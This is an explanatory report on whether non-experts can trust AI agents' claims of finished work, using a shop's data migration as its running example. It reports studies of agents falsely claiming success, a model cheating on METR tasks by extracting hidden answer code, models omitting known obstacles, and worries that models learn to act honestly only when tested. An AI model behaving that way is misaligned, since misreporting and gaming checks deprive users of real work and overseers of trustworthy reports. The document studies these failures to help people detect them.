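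False reports of success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In the failed runs that Advani inspected, Qwen tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani found a higher rate of false success reports in AppWorld, a test in which coding agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. These agents record their own verdict, success or fail, in a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret any wording. They recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the figure leaves out runs that ended without a verdict. Advani also excluded two of the four agent designs because they recorded success whenever they finished a run, even if the task had failed.

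### AI judges and simpler detectors

An owner who can't assess the work herself might ask a second AI model to read the first one's record and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five models in this role on tau2-bench and scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing at random scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Across five kinds of prompt, the highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did no better when it also received the full task specification.

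Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident language as evidence of completion. They rated failed runs that ended with a phrase like "successfully updated" as much more complete than failed runs that ended with an admission. But when Sonnet 4.5 judged runs without seeing the closing message, its score rose only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the message's wording can't be the whole explanation. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

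Advani presents the judges' scores on AppWorld, which were no higher than 0.54, as a second failure. These scores are hard to interpret because the sample contained only failed runs, half with a false claim of success and half with an admitted failure. A judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure would have had no basis for ranking one half above the other, and would have scored about 0.5.

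Much simpler programs did better on tau2-bench. Advani trained them on runs with known outcomes to recognise words and word pairs that tend to accompany a false success. On tasks outside the training data, the programs scored about 0.83 to 0.85. When Advani used one to flag the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms.

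These detectors pick up patterns of language and never look at whether the refund exists. A detector trained on airline runs and applied to retail, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70, though 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain recovered most of the loss. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, 20–25% of verdicts changed, for detectors and judges alike. (Advani also trained a detector for AppWorld, which scored 0.95, but it separated false successes from admitted failures, and the agents' own verdicts already do that.)

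The shop owner couldn't build a detector, because she has only one migration and can't label it. A company that runs thousands of similar migrations could hire engineers to label a few hundred and use a detector to decide which of the others to inspect.

### What a claim of success is worth

How much should the owner trust a message that the job is done? The answer depends on how often the agent succeeds at jobs like hers and how often it claims success after failing. If s is the agent's success rate, f is the share of failures that it reports as successes, and it reports every real success, then

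chance that a claim is true = s / (s + f × (1 − s))

In Advani's airline and retail tasks, agents succeeded about 78% of the time. At that rate, with f at 45%, 100 jobs produce 78 true claims of success and about 10 false ones, so about 89% of the claims are true. If the agent succeeds at only 30% of jobs and f stays the same, 100 jobs produce 30 true claims and about 32 false ones, so only 49% are true. The table gives the result for three values of f, taken from Advani's telecoms, airline and AppWorld figures.

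| Agent's success rate | f = 3% | f = 45% | f = 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.7% | 95% | 92% |
| 78% | 99% | 89% | 82% |
| 60% | 98% | 77% | 66% |
| 30% | 93% | 49% | 36% |
| 10% | 79% | 20% | 13% |

A claim of success multiplies the odds of success by 1/f. With f at 45%, it slightly more than doubles them, whatever the task. That makes success very likely if the odds were already good, but may leave it no more likely than a coin toss if they were poor. If an agent claimed success after every failure, f would be 100%, and the owner would learn nothing from the claim.

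Claims of success are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, unless agents report their failures much more often as tasks get harder. For a claim to be as reliable at a 30% success rate as at 78%, f would have to fall from 45% to about 5%. On AppWorld, f did fall with difficulty, but only from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest.

The shop's agent gets 60% of migrations right, so with f at 45%, a claim of success would be true 77% of the time. An engineer who has watched agents attempt similar jobs could make a similar rough estimate, but the owner doesn't know s or f. She may trust the agent's report on the migration because she has seen it do well on small, easy jobs, where most of its claims are true.

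### A test score that depends on cheating

Agents can also mislead an automatic check, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on the tasks that METR (2026) uses to measure time horizons. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

METR usually counts these runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest, although the model and its runs were the same. METR notes that the prompts and task wording may also affect how often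 a model cheats.

A novice who accepts whatever passes a visible test is counting cheating as success. Suppose the owner tells the agent that the job is finished when the total number of orders on the new screen matches the old total. The agent could satisfy her by loading the missing orders or by making the screen display the old total, and she would see the same number either way. The 11.3-hour figure may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. But a user who needed the work done would have got nothing useful from the runs where it cheated.

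### Does training reward the appearance of success?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that the way developers train agents may be the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more common. If the grader can't see everything the agent did, a convincing report on half-finished work may score as well as finished work, and better than an honest admission that the work is unfinished. This hardly matters on easy tasks, because the agent can do the work with little effort. On long and tedious tasks, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

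Misreporting could also develop without fooling any grader. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, training never separates the goal of finishing the task from the goal of reporting that it is finished. A model that had learned the second goal would report accurately until someone gave it a job too tedious to finish, which it would also report as finished.

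Smyth and colleagues cite some evidence that training is part of the cause. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in accuracy. METR has found that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks, as would be expected if training contributes to it.

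Other findings fit this explanation less well. On AppWorld, the share of failures that agents reported as successes fell as tasks got harder. Most of those models also came out before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning for long agent tasks, yet they often misreported. Earlier training on human feedback may have created a similar pressure, though. The model that restated a faulty proof correctly and then approved it may have misread the proof, which requires no incentive to mislead.

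According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried to remedy false reports of success by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, and 93.6% of their reports on such runs were misleading. The remedy may have been too narrow, or the way models are graded in training may be only part of the cause. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with a grader given only the final report and once with a grader that checks the report against the full record. Smyth and colleagues didn't run this test, and they describe the training explanation as a possibility.

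### What developers measure in their own models

Developers now test models for false reports before release and describe the tests in documents called system cards. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims to the user without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding work.

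OpenAI has several tests of this kind. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, covers deception in coding tasks and the model's behaviour when its search tool is broken. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, also covers a test for "blocker deception", which appears again in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November. OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The shop's agent would be doing this if it knew that an old file format had blocked a year of orders and left that out of its message.

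Newer models are therefore not reliably more candid. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that count covers much more than false reports. OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how it described its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles out of its reports. Anthropic has also released newer models since OverclaimBench tested Opus 5 and Fable 5. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

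Even a fall in detected false reports would be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed much less cheating and concealment, since they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. A model that reports honestly only when it recognises a test would do well in a system card's evaluations and still mislead the shop owner.

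## What an operator without expertise can check

The agent's closing message can't settle whether the migration worked, so the shop owner has to look at the new system herself. How much she learns by looking depends on the part of the job. Results fall into four classes, according to what it takes to judge them:

| Class of result | Examples from the migration |
|---|---|
| Visible at once | Whether the new screen opens, the till connects and a regular customer's address is right |
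| Visible only later | A missing year of orders, a father and son merged into one customer |
| Visible only through the agent's own evidence | Whether last night's backup worked, whether the old and new order totals match |
| Visible only to an expert | Whether the table design is sound, whether the staff logins keep strangers out |

The owner needs no training to notice faults that become visible only later. She will discover the missing year when a customer returns something bought that year, and the merged customer records when the son receives his father's bill. But the agent wiped the old system at stage ten, so by then she may have nothing to restore the records from.

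She can find some of these faults sooner by looking for them. If she has kept her paper receipts, she can look up ten orders at random. But if one year in ten is missing, she has a 35% chance of picking no order from that year. If she picks one receipt from each year, she will find the gap. This works because the fault is large. The father and son are one pair among perhaps 5,000 customers, so a random sample of 100 customers has only about a 4% chance of including either of them.

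Results are harder to check when the only evidence comes from the agent, because that evidence is easy to read and may be wrong. The owner can understand a line that reads "backup completed", but the agent wrote the program that produced it, and the program may record only that a job ran, not whether the file can be restored.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of checking AI-produced research by strength. Formal proofs come first, followed by tests that a computer can run, with human judgement and an AI model's opinion at the bottom. But a strong check, such as restoring a backup, is useless to someone who doesn't know it exists. Experts can also lack the evidence they need. Of the 24 research systems examined in the paper, 83% came with public code, but only 38% with the records needed to reproduce a run.

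### A healthcare platform built without a programmer

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator in much the same position as the shop owner. She had no formal training in software engineering, and she used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice that she could not have built alone. The platform was in real use; it handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

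She didn't try to read the code. She described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan before the agent started work. The finished change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that hadn't seen the development conversation. She could then try it out in staging, a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the coding agents had no access to the live data.

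Staging worked well for anything she could see. She could open a page or run through a task and judge whether it behaved as she intended. Ferris and Bonilla don't list the faults she caught this way, so there is no catch rate to report. They do describe failures that staging could not reveal:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
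- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks never ran and the other 80 passed, a report like this would show 100%.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

In each case the operator relied on evidence from software that agents had written. She therefore had the agents deliberately recreate a known failure and confirmed that the relevant check failed, because "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Ferris and Bonilla compared her accumulated checks with 84 items from published security standards and US health-privacy rules and found that they covered 69. That is impressive for someone without training, although covering an item on a list doesn't make a platform secure.

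The account covers one operator on one platform, with no comparison group. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that her way of working reduced the number of defects or would be enough for anyone else. They acknowledge that the account may be too favourable because she had a part in creating both the platform and its checks. She also had months to learn from failures, whereas the shop owner gets one migration.

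The *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a more optimistic case, in which a professor of primary-school studies specified an app, had an AI tool write it, tested it and corrected its bugs without expert help. The tool still made significant mistakes. The professor was already a skilled user of software and AI tools, and she co-wrote the paper. Her success fits what happened in staging at the healthcare practice, since someone who knows what an app should do can find and report many of the faults in its visible behaviour.

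### Judging an agent's finished work

People also miss errors that take no technical knowledge to spot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026, reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In one study, participants used the agent for everyday errands, such as working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that errand ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of the three arrived at the correct answer.

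Another study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took longer to use, and the comparison is rough because the summaries accompanied different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

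The researchers then built a new interface around the list, with links from each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. They tested it against a copy of the standard interface on 12 new participants. Each participant judged eight finished answers, four with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
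| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The study was too small to establish any of the overall differences, since the confidence intervals for accuracy, time and confidence all include zero. The small gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting fewer right answers, two with the standard interface and none with the new one. They did not find more errors, since the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

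The higher confidence in wrong answers is more worrying. The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent recorded as met, even when that record was wrong. The researchers think these ticks may have contributed to participants' false confidence.

The results probably understate a novice's difficulty. The participants worked at a technology firm and had some experience with agents. They could use the web freely, and many checked an answer by doing the task themselves, which the shop owner can't do with a data migration. But she has the advantage of knowing her own customers, while the participants were checking someone else's errands.

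### How much does expertise help?

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of novices and experts. It reports a survey of 162 people who write software by instructing an AI tool, divided equally among non-developers, novice developers and professionals. All three groups held similar views of the code's quality and agreed that it can look correct despite deeper problems, but they handled it differently. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never did. The typical non-developer agreed that they gave up on fixing code because they couldn't understand it, while the typical professional disagreed.

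Practice seems to matter more than job title. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. People who did more coding without AI still checked more often. The answers are self-reported, so the survey doesn't show whether anyone's checks found anything. Fawzy and colleagues wrote that no study had directly measured how the gap between people's confidence and the quality of their code varies with experience.

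Observations of people at work support this. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an analysis of livestreamed coding sessions in which one non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the AI tool. Novices do notice other kinds of problem. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), student software engineers reported AI output that didn't suit their project considerably more often than output that was incorrect. Unsuitable output may have been more common, but the shop owner would probably show the same pattern, because she can tell that a screen is wrong for her shop more easily than that a calculation behind it is wrong.

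Experts make mistakes here too, particularly about security. In a study Perry and colleagues first released in 2022, 47 people with varied programming experience attempted five security-related tasks. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the AI less and put more work into their prompts wrote more secure code.

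Other studies have found mixed effects of AI assistance on code security. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which it led to at most 10% more critical security bugs, and another in which it improved security, but only on more complex problems. In the paper's own experiment, 44 professional developers each completed one task with GitHub Copilot and another without AI. Copilot helped them write working code but didn't significantly improve the code's security. Only two participants explicitly considered security in their prompts. Many didn't recognise that their finished code was insecure, even though the researchers had told them it would be evaluated for security.

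Those developers had at least a year of experience in the programming language, but some of them were still novices at the part of the job that mattered. Someone who hires a programmer to check a login system may therefore get a person who can't judge it either. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed, citing one study in which programming experience clearly improved people's results with AI, one that found no significant effect, and one in which AI made experts perform worse.

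Training can also make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge whether AI-written programs were correct. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. They misjudged 31.3% of programs from the original model and 45.7% of programs from the same model after training with rewards designed to imitate human evaluation. That training had barely improved the model's ability to write correct programs.

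The way the students checked programs explains much of this. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the students' tests but failed on other inputs, and that were harder to read. The models were small even for 2024, and the researchers deliberately based the reward on a weak check, so the effect on a current agent could be quite different. But the shop owner's checks are simpler than the students', and an agent trained to satisfy people like them would easily pass hers.

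### Asking for an explanation or a second opinion

The easiest substitute for expertise is to ask the agent to explain what it did. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this on ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. Each read plain-language explanations of eight AI-written analyses of marketing data and listed any shortcomings they found. Virk and Liu warned them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to restate its method in their own words, and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

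The participants found a variety of real flaws, but none reliably. They all missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Most failed to notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored holidays, which is a marketing matter rather than a programming one. They were also better at spotting mistakes in the text than at noticing omissions.

Clearer explanations helped participants notice one obvious flaw. The AI was asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed this in the original version. In a follow-up with 18 people, eight of nine noticed it when the explanation set out each step separately. Only four of nine did when each step also came with alternative methods, which two participants described as too technical. These groups are tiny, and Virk and Liu didn't test any experts. The researchers had also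 corrected the explanations by hand to match the code, so an agent's own explanations are likely to be worse.

An explanation would help the shop owner most when she knows more than the agent about a decision it made. If the agent wrote that it had merged customers with the same name and address, she might remember the father and son who share both. An explanation wouldn't help with the missing year of orders if the agent never noticed that they had failed to load.

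She could instead ask a second agent to review the work. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), people and an AI judge assessed the same customer-service runs. The judge rejected only 1.8% of the runs that people had passed, but it passed 39.9% of those they had failed. Suppose a judge with these error rates reviewed 100 of the shop's migrations, 60 of which were correct. It would approve about 59 of the correct ones and 16 of the 40 incorrect ones, so an approved migration would have a 79% chance of being correct.

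That is a useful improvement on 60%, but it is close to the 77% chance of success that the agent's own claim would imply if the agent also claimed success after 45% of its failures. The owner can't assume that combining the two would do much better, because a confident closing message can mislead an AI judge too. A judge with the full record might do better, since the study limited how much of each run the judge could read, and 57 of the 120 human-labelled runs exceeded that limit. On whether the agent had followed company policy, none of the four automatic evaluators agreed with people more closely than a rule that always answered "compliant". The human annotators also found that question hard.

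A second agent can catch more if it examines the data directly, such as by counting the orders in both systems. The owner would need to know to ask for this. She would also have to judge what the second agent had looked at, as the operator at the healthcare practice had to with her reviewing agents. Those agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have been prone to the same oversights.

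### Ready-made tests and paid experts

A ready-made test lets a novice use the knowledge of whoever wrote it. If the company selling the new system supplied a program that compared every order in the old and new records, the owner could run it and read the result without understanding how it worked. The program would catch the missing year, but it would miss the merged customers if every order had survived under the wrong name.

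The operator would still have to know that a test can pass even when something it doesn't measure is wrong. Even trained people can easily forget this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Ferris and Bonilla's case suggests three questions a novice could ask about any test. Does it measure the result she wants, or something that usually goes along with it? Is there evidence that it ran? Would she notice if part of it hadn't?

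The healthcare operator's habit of breaking things on purpose also works without programming skill. The shop owner could delete one order from a spare copy of the new records and see whether the comparison program reports it missing. If it doesn't, a clean result from the program is little evidence that the records match. She needs a copy that is safe to damage, and she has to think of trying this.

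The remaining option is to pay an expert. An engineer could restore a backup, test the logins and compare the orders year by year, probably in much less time than the migration would take by hand. Together, these checks cover all four classes of result. Reading through the agent's output is a much weaker check. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also didn't always act on the problems they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, and in 17% of cases where it was right.

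Rating videos involves more opinion than restoring a backup, so an engineer should do better than 44% on the migration. The owner still has to choose someone with the right speciality and bring them in before the agent wipes the old system. She would also learn more by asking whether the backup can be restored than by asking whether everything looks all right. For someone who means harm, hiring an expert is also risky, because the expert may recognise what the work is for and either report it or refuse to help.

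## When unreliability limits a novice and when retries remove the limit

If the agent gets each of the ten stages right 90% of the time, it completes the whole migration correctly 35% of the time, and the shop owner can't do better than that. An expert supervising the same agent who caught and fixed 90% of the bad stages would raise the success rate to 99% for each stage and about 90% for the whole migration.

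The expert adds just over 55 percentage points with this agent, and less with a more reliable one:

| Agent's success rate per stage | Novice's cap | Same agent with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 82% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |

Catching 90% of errors is a high standard. In *EduPanel*, experts caught only 44% of planted errors. An engineer who caught and fixed that share would get the migration right 56% of the time.

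A novice can gain more from the agent than an expert does, even if she is less likely to succeed with it. An engineer who could do the migration by hand with an 85% chance of success gains about 5 points by supervising the agent instead. The owner had almost no chance alone, so she gains nearly 35 points. An assessor who compared only the final success rates might wrongly conclude that the agent mainly helps experts.

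### Five attempts at the same job

The owner could also run the migration again. Suppose she starts each time from an untouched copy of the old records, recognises a failed migration when she sees one, and the runs are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − 0.35)^n

With five attempts, the chance that at least one migration succeeds is 88%, nearly as good as with an expert. If the novice can see which stages fail, she needs much less repetition. Repeating each failed stage once raises the success rate of every stage to 99% and of the whole migration to 90%, and adds only one extra stage on average. So when failures are visible, a novice who is willing to repeat a stage does as well as an expert who catches 90% of errors.

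Silent failures remove this advantage. After five runs the owner has five systems that all open normally. There is still an 88% chance that at least one of them is correct, but she can't tell which, so the one she picks is correct 35% of the time, the same as if she had stopped after the first run.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compared how often repeated attempts produce a right answer with how often automatic methods select one. A small model of the time attempted a set of mathematics problems many times. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts per problem, and for 98.4% with 10,000. The paper also tested two automatic ways of choosing an answer, taking the most common one or using a second model to score them. Over the same range, the better result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems.

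The owner could compare her five systems in a similar way. If four of them show 12,000 orders and the fifth shows 10,800, she has a reason to distrust the fifth. This works only if the agent makes different mistakes each time. An agent that can't read the older file format will probably drop the same year of orders in every run, so all five totals will agree.

### Failures that end the search

Most jobs can fail in both visible and silent ways. A sensible owner would keep trying until a run showed no obvious fault, and then stop. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and x the chance that it fails in a way that makes her stop, because the result looks fine. Any other failure just leads to another attempt. If she can try as often as she likes,

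chance of ending with a correct result = s / (s + x)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for trusting an agent's claim of success, since both give the share of apparent successes that are real. With s at 35%, the results are:

| Share of failures that are visible | Up to five attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Half | 52% | 52% |
| 90% | 79% | 84% |
| All | 88% | 100% |

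When half the failures are visible, retries add 17 points, almost all of them within the first few attempts. After that, only a better way of recognising failure would help.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this ceiling in practice. They had models write short programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set on the programs that passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model, even with unlimited attempts.

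They also found that extra attempts can make things worse. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. The owner should therefore trust a migration that looks right on the twentieth attempt less than one that looked right on the first. When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. It can also be zero for the owner. If half of the failures are visible, a migration that looks fine is wrong 48% of the time, so she is better off not starting if the loss from trusting a faulty system would be more than about 1.1 times the value of a correct one. The models in the study are old, so its numbers are weak evidence about current agents, but the ceiling exists for any agent whose failures sometimes pass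 the check.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 office tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and software access requests, using a program to compare the resulting records with the correct ones. Across 12 models, 67% of the 79,853 failed runs looked successful in that they ended normally, included at least one attempted change to the records and had no explicit error in the last response from the agent's tools. In one failed run, the system refused to upgrade an employee's access, but the agent told him that it had made the change. He would have found out as soon as he tried to use it, so some of these failures would soon be noticed.

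### Attempts that fail together

The 88% figure for five attempts is also correct only if the runs are independent, and there is good evidence that they are not. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's records of AI models attempting the same task several times. In 83% of these sets of runs, every run had the same outcome. If the runs had been independent, with a success rate that depended only on the model and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60%.

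The difference could arise without the runs influencing each other, because a mix of easy and hard tasks of the same length would also make them agree. Zhao adds that runs launched together may share a fault in the computer system, or use settings that make the model respond almost identically each time. The cause matters when deciding whether to retry, because waiting a day might get around a computer fault but won't make a task easier for the agent.

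In the extreme case, which Zhao also considers, the agent either always or never succeeds at any given task. An agent with a 35% success rate can then do 35 out of 100 such migrations and can't do the other 65. Five attempts leave the owner's chance of success at 35%, even if every failure is obvious. A less extreme mixture might have 25 migrations that always succeed, 55 that never do and 20 that succeed half the time. One attempt still gives a 35% chance, five give 44%, and further attempts can't raise it above 45%.

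Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times with each model, which shows how far real agents are from independence:

| Model | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 31 | 68 |

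If runs were independent and all tasks equally hard, even Kimi-K3 would solve practically every task at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do about equally well on a single attempt, but 20 attempts add 13 points for Astra and 37 for Kimi-K3. An operator who can recognise success would therefore do better retrying with Kimi-K3, while one who can't would do about equally well with either. Astra's advantage is that it is more likely to repeat a success on the same task. An assessor who knew only the single-attempt scores would miss both differences.

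The figures also suggest that switching to another agent can work better than rerunning the same one. Kimi-K3 failed all 20 attempts on only 31 tasks, so it must have solved at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved. A novice can switch agents without technical skill if the first agent's failure is visible.

Another option is to let one agent keep working instead of starting again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same total amount of computing. Separate attempts helped most on question-answering tests and least where the agent works in an environment that keeps its state from one step to the next, as in software engineering. The migration is this kind of job, so five fresh starts may help the owner less than one longer run at the same price. Allowing agents to submit revised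 answers improved results on all five non-cyber tests. Telling them whether each answer was correct mattered most on two of these, one of expert-level questions and one of software engineering tasks.

### Cheap failures and costly ones

Li and colleagues reset the records before every attempt, so a failed run could not spoil the next. The shop cannot do this unless someone copies its records beforehand. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent had made a change or caused a side effect that it should not have. An owner who retries without undoing these changes gives the agent a harder job than the one it just failed.

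Some failures make a retry impossible, as when the agent wipes the only copy of the old records. The formula s / (s + x) still applies if x also includes these failures. When every failure is final, x is 65% and the owner's chance of success is 35%, however easily she can see what went wrong. A spare copy of the records would lower x without making the agent more reliable.

The cap on a novice therefore depends on whether failures are visible and on what they cost. The table applies this to the shop and, in general terms, to people who mean harm:

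| Kind of failure | What retries do | Example at the shop | Harmful goals of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and cheap | Raise the chance of success, often by a lot | Trying page layouts on a test copy | Fraud or opportunistic break-ins where any of many victims will do |
| Visible and costly | Little, because there may be only one attempt | Switching over the till on a busy day | Disrupting one well-guarded organisation that would respond to a failed attempt |
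| Silent and cheap | Little, because the operator can't choose between the results | Writing a backup program that nobody tests | Producing technical plans for harm that the person can neither judge nor test |
| Silent and costly | Almost nothing | Wiping the old records after a faulty migration | Making weapons that need scarce materials and expert judgement of the result |

These are tendencies, and a real goal can move from one row to another. A reliable ready-made test reveals failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, and a safe place to practise lets a novice fail without serious consequences. People can also change their goals. Someone who only wants money can pick victims against whom a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, while someone who wants to harm a particular organisation has to work within the conditions that target sets.

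Trying many targets weakens the limit more than retrying one. If an agent has a 5% chance of success against any one target, repeated attempts at a single target may add little to that chance if they tend to fail together. A person who tries 100 targets once each has a 99.4% chance of at least one success and can expect about five. The person doesn't need to know in advance which targets will work, so this holds even if the agent would always succeed against five of them and never against the other 95. The attempts must be independent across targets, however, because if the agent makes the same disabling mistake every time, trying 100 targets is no better than trying one.

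Silent failure matters less here too, because the person can use every result instead of choosing one. A fraudster can send all 100 messages without judging which are convincing, because the replies will show that. The shop owner, however, can't run her business on five customer databases to find out which is right.

### Cost per success

Two security firms have argued that, for attacks on computer systems, an agent's success rate is less informative than what each success costs. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents running on three models from 2025 attempted ten test websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real incident. The agents solved nine. The measure is simple to calculate:

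cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

On three of the nine websites, the agents succeeded in only 30–60% of runs. At about $2 per run, each success cost roughly $3 to $7. The agent would be unreliable by the shop's standards, but $7 would deter few attackers. Wiz Research and Irregular consider cost per success a suitable measure because attackers can aim at many systems, retry without consequences and succeed only occasionally. They treated these websites as solved because four or five runs would probably produce a success.

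The measure leaves out the cost of building the agent, fitting it to a target and paying anyone involved. When the agents had to find weaknesses across the whole set of websites without a specific target, they solved fewer challenges and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. No run solved the tenth website, so no budget for retries would have helped there.

The blog essay *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* argues more broadly that an attacker can ask for twenty versions of something and use only the best, while one wrong decision by a defender's automated system may shut down a working service. But someone has to recognise the best version. Most people can judge whether a fraudulent message sounds plausible. A novice who receives twenty pieces of technical work is in the same position as the owner with her five systems, unless the novice can easily try them all.

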